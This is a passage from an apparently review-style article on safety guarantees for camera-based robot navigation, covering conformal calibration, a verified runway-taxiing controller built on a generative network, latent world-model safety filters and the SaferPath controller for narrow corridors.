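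If the change is larger, the error rate can be anything. Suppose that one building in ten has glass doors, that the network always misses them, and that none of the calibration rooms had one. With a nominal error rate of 5%, the actual rate could reach 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. A larger margin would hardly help, because it only enlarges the boxes around obstacles the network has found, and a missed door has no box to enlarge.

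Dixit and colleagues also assume that obstacles stand still and that the robot knows its own position, both of which are doubtful in a colon. A calibration set for an endoscope would also need data from 200 patients with known wall positions, because 200 images from one patient provide little evidence about the next.

Later studies try to relax the condition or make better use of the enlarged obstacles. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) bounds the error in predicting a robot's motion without calibration data from the place where the robot will drive. It instead uses data from places that look similar, and so assumes that similar-looking places produce similar errors. A wet floor that looks dry would violate this assumption. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026)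 passes calibrated obstacle regions to a controller designed to ensure that a safe command always exists. This matters in a corridor, where enlarging both walls can leave no permitted command.

### A proof over generated runways

Katz and colleagues replaced the missing formula for images with a learned one. They trained a generative adversarial network on 10,000 pictures of one runway from a flight simulator. In this kind of network, a generator produces images and a second network learns to distinguish them from the training pictures. The trained generator takes four numbers and produces an 8 by 16 pixel image. Two of the numbers are the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading. The other two account for everything else that changes the picture, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view.

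If the generator's output feeds directly into the controller, the two networks form a single network with four inputs instead of 128. A verifier can handle that. (The researchers first had to copy the generator into a simpler network of ReLU units, since most verifiers accept little else.)

They divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier bounded the steering angle over all the images the generator could produce there. Together with the equations of motion, these bounds determine which cells the aircraft could reach next. The program then worked backwards from the edges of the runway and marked every cell from which the aircraft might leave the runway, much like the elimination used to build a shield.

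The proof shows that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting points. It is inconclusive for those near the edge where the aircraft points outwards. If the initial heading is within 10° of the runway's direction, the aircraft reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and remains there. These results hold even if the worst image appears at every step, so they cover persistent errors, which the Markov chain model of the hallway car does not.

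The runway is 20 m wide and each cell is about 17 cm wide, so the cells are fine enough there. In the 0.9 m gap, a single cell would be wider than the clearance on one side of the robot. A proof for a confined space would need much smaller cells and tighter bounds on the steering.

### When the generator is wrong

The proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. It may not cover any real pictures, because the generator is unlikely to match one exactly in all 128 pixels. Katz and colleagues therefore used the verifier to find the generated image closest to each training picture. They compare generators by what they call recall, the share of training pictures whose closest generated image is within a chosen distance.

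Recall doesn't extend the proof to images that are only close to the generated ones. To cover those images, the verifier would have to allow for noise in every generated image, up to at least the measured distance. Katz and colleagues leave adding this noise to future work.

A poor generator can make a proof easier. One of the researchers' generators produced only views that fall between the dashes of the centreline, so a controller that swerved whenever a dash appeared could have passed a proof based on it. The researchers noticed the defect, confirmed it with the recall measure and used a better generator.

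A generator can also make the opposite error and produce unrealistic images, which can make the proof fail needlessly. The better generator did this near the limits of its two extra inputs, so the team reduced each input's range from ±1 to ±0.8, excluding 36% of the possible combinations. The reduction had little effect on recall, but it shows how much the scope of such a proof depends on the designer's judgement.

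Recall also measures only how well the generator covers the training pictures, which come from a 200 m stretch of one simulated runway. A generator could match every one of them and still leave out rain or darkness, and the researchers list other weather and times of day as future work. Similarly, a generator trained on clean colons would leave out blood and fluid, so a proof based on it would not cover the conditions that make a camera unreliable.

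Waite and colleagues' model of missing laser beams in the hallway has the same weakness, but it is easier to check because each predicted beam is either missing or not. Images are harder to compare because there is no agreed measure of how close two must be for a controller to treat them alike.

### A safety filter in a learned simulation

Some harm is hard to express as a distance. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted to stop a robot arm from spilling sweets out of an open bag. Nobody has good equations for how sweets move in a soft bag, so they used a world model, a network trained to predict the effect of the robot's actions. It compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, called a latent, and predicts the next latent from the current one and the action.

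Another network, trained on labelled images, gives each latent z a score ℓ(z) that is negative if the failure has already happened. The safety value of a latent is then

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)},

where z′ is the latent that the world model predicts after action a. V is the lowest score the robot will meet if it acts as safely as it can from now on. If V is negative, the robot is going to fail whatever it does.

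Suppose the current score is 0.6. If the arm slows down, the lowest future score is 0.4, and if it keeps pulling, the lowest is −0.2. V is 0.4, because the arm can still slow down. After the arm has kept pulling, V is −0.2, even if nothing has spilled yet. The filter checks the predicted V before each action. If the prediction is above a threshold, the policy's action goes ahead. Otherwise the filter substitutes the action it estimates to be safest.

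The elimination method for building shields follows the same logic, but it needs a complete list of states, which is impractical here because each latent has 98,304 numbers. The researchers instead used reinforcement learning to train a network that approximates V, using practice runs only inside the world model.

### Fewer spills, and the wrong sweets

Nakamura and colleagues used a physical Franka arm to test a policy that had learned a bad way to lift the bag. The policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Three of those four spills involved a single sweet. A good policy dropped one sweet in 15 runs with the filter and one in 15 without it, so the filter doesn't seem to interfere much when the policy is already safe.

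They also tested a simulated car that has to avoid a round obstacle, a task that is closer to navigation and has an exact solution for comparison. Of 250 starting positions from which a perfect controller would always stay safe, the image-based filter kept the car safe from 240. A filter trained the same way but given the car's true position kept it safe from 246, so using images reduced safety only slightly. Still, with the image-based filter, 4% of runs ended in collisions that a perfect controller would have avoided.

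In another simulated task, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. It caused a failure in 36% of runs with no filter and 20% with the latent filter. A filter based on constrained reinforcement learning, which estimates the risk of a violation, reduced the rate to 28%. A stricter limit on risk lowered it to 22%, but the arm then failed to finish the task in 70% of runs.

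The theory behind the filter is exact, but the world model, the failure score and the approximation of V are learned, so Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation has no formal assurances. Even a perfect solution would guarantee only that the robot does its best to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

That representation did not work for every bag. The filter still prevented spills with bags of a different colour and on a black tablecloth, but it failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the encoder recognised these bags as bags, but that the part that predicts motion had only learned how the original ones move.

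### Wrong predictions that raise no alarm

According to *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), a safety filter can miss even a familiar kind of failure when the world model's predictions about an unfamiliar situation are too optimistic. One remedy is to train several prediction networks and treat a situation as unsafe when their predictions disagree. This remedy failed in a simulation in *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026), where a slippery zone made a car travel 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks had all been trained on the same data, which included no slippery zone, so they made similar wrong predictions and the car hit an obstacle.

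Cao and Bansal compare the predicted latent with the latent computed from the next camera image. The difference determines a radius around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest V within that radius. When predictions are accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely intervenes. In the slippery zone, the errors grew and the filter steered the car away in time.

They set the radius by adaptive conformal inference, which corrects itself as the robot drives and doesn't need new situations to resemble old ones. Let a be the error rate the radius currently aims for and α the rate the designer wants. After each step,

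a ← a + λ(α − miss),

where miss is 1 if the last prediction error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, each miss lowers a by 0.045, which widens the radius, and each success raises it by 0.005. The two balance when one prediction in ten is a miss. Over T steps, the share of misses differs from α by at most (0.9 + 0.05)/(0.05T), which is 9.5 percentage points after 200 steps and about 1 point after 2,000.

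This bound holds for any sequence of events, but it limits only the number of misses, not when they occur. Twenty misses in a row beside a wall would satisfy it as well as twenty spread over an open floor. It also doesn't limit collisions, because a miss is only a poor prediction. Cao and Bansal cap the radius to keep the filter from becoming too cautious. They set the cap using calibration runs, so their full guarantee again requires new runs to resemble old ones.

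### An obstacle the latent leaves out

Comparing predictions with observations wouldn't reveal an obstacle that the encoder leaves out, because the obstacle would be missing from both. An encoder can leave out an obstacle even when it is in plain view. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, placed a block at random in a simulated U-shaped maze, through which a planner steers a ball. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. The standard world model gave both scenes of every pair almost the same latent, and its filter made the same decision for both.

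They compared this filter with two others. For one, they added safety labels to the world model's training. For the other, they left the world model unchanged and trained a separate encoder on the safety labels. They calibrated all three filters on recorded hazards so that each would accept a hazardous push with at most 2% probability.

| Source of the latent | Hazards accepted | Hazards from the block accepted | Safe pushes refused | Goals reached |
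|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The filter on the standard world model can't detect the block, but it still meets its 2% target by rejecting many pushes near the walls, which evidently cause most of the hazards in the data. The conformal bound is correct, but it is an average over all hazards, so a rare kind can have a much higher rate. Someone who cares about one kind of obstacle, such as a polyp or a cable on the floor, would have to calibrate on that kind separately.

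A latent that mixes safe and dangerous situations also makes a filter overcautious. Mootz and colleagues grouped the recorded pushes by similar latents and similar actions. A filter that makes one decision per group would have to block the whole group to block a single hazard. About 96% of safe pushes shared a group with a hazard under the standard world model, compared with about 45% under the separate encoder. The actual filters make finer distinctions and block fewer safe pushes, but the ranking was similar.

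Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 48% of its runs ended in contact with a wall or the block. The separate encoder reduced the share of runs ending in contact to 7%. So far the comparison covers only one maze and one world model. The bound applies to the random pushes in the recorded data, not to those a planner would choose.

### SaferPath in narrow corridors

The most direct evidence on confined spaces comes from *SaferPath* (Zhang, Jiang and Chen, 2026), which tested robots with only a colour camera in simulated narrow corridors. Three existing navigation networks, GNM, ViNT and NoMaD, turn camera images directly into a short path. None reached the goal in any of its 50 trials. The researchers then added a constrained controller that adjusts each network's suggested path before the robot moves.

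| Network | Success alone | Success with SaferPath | Collisions per trial alone | Collisions per trial with SaferPath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 0% | 76% | 4.36 | 0.42 |
| NoMaD | 0% | 54% | 4.10 | 0.52 |
| ViNT | 0% | 80% | 4.04 | 0.16 |

These improvements are far too large to be due to chance. But a trial counts as a success if the robot reaches the goal in time, even if it touches a wall. The best combination still had eight collisions in 50 trials.

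SaferPath estimates depth from the colour image with a pre-trained network, Depth Anything V2, and converts the result into a map that scores each area by how safe it is to cross. An optimiser then searches near the suggested path for one whose score stays within a limit across the robot's full width. If it finds none, the robot stops and turns towards the side with more free space until a path appears.

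The optimiser can only stretch or shrink the network's path forwards and sideways. If that path is a straight line into an obstacle, it has no sideways component to stretch, so the controller can shorten the path but can't bend it around the obstacle. The robot then depends on the rule that makes it stop and turn. Removing that rule from the ViNT version reduced success from 80% to 70% and raised collisions from 0.16 to 1.14 per trial.

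Removing the depth-based map lowered success surprisingly little, to 60%, but raised collisions to 1.34 per trial. The safety constraint therefore mainly keeps the robot off the walls, and accounts for less than half of the improvement over ViNT's original 0% success. Replacing the new optimiser with a conventional one brought success back to zero, which suggests that finding a usable path quickly enough was a large part of the problem.

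The constraint applies to the estimated map, which has no guaranteed error bound. If the depth network misjudges a glass door or a bare wall, the controller can satisfy every constraint and still cause a collision. The depth values are also relative, scaled from 0 to 1. If each image is scaled separately, the same limit can mean a different clearance in metres whenever the farthest object changes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the robot can hit obstacles outside the camera's view, which is a serious limitation in a corridor, where the nearest walls are beside the robot.

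They also ran the system on a physical Unitree Go2, using only colour images from its camera, and show it passing through narrow spaces and avoiding moving obstacles. They don't report success rates or corridor widths for these runs, so the results can't be compared with those of SEA-Nav, whose robot used a laser to get through a 0.6 m passage.

Conformal calibration could in principle give SaferPath the bound it lacks. Dixit and colleagues point out that their method works with any perception system in which a single number controls how much space counts as occupied, and SaferPath's limit on the safety score is such a number. A designer could find the limit that would have protected the robot in each of 200 corridors, rank these limits from least to most strict, and use the 191st. But a few corridors with badly wrong depth estimates would determine the limit for all the others, and at that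 limit the controller might find no path through a narrow corridor.
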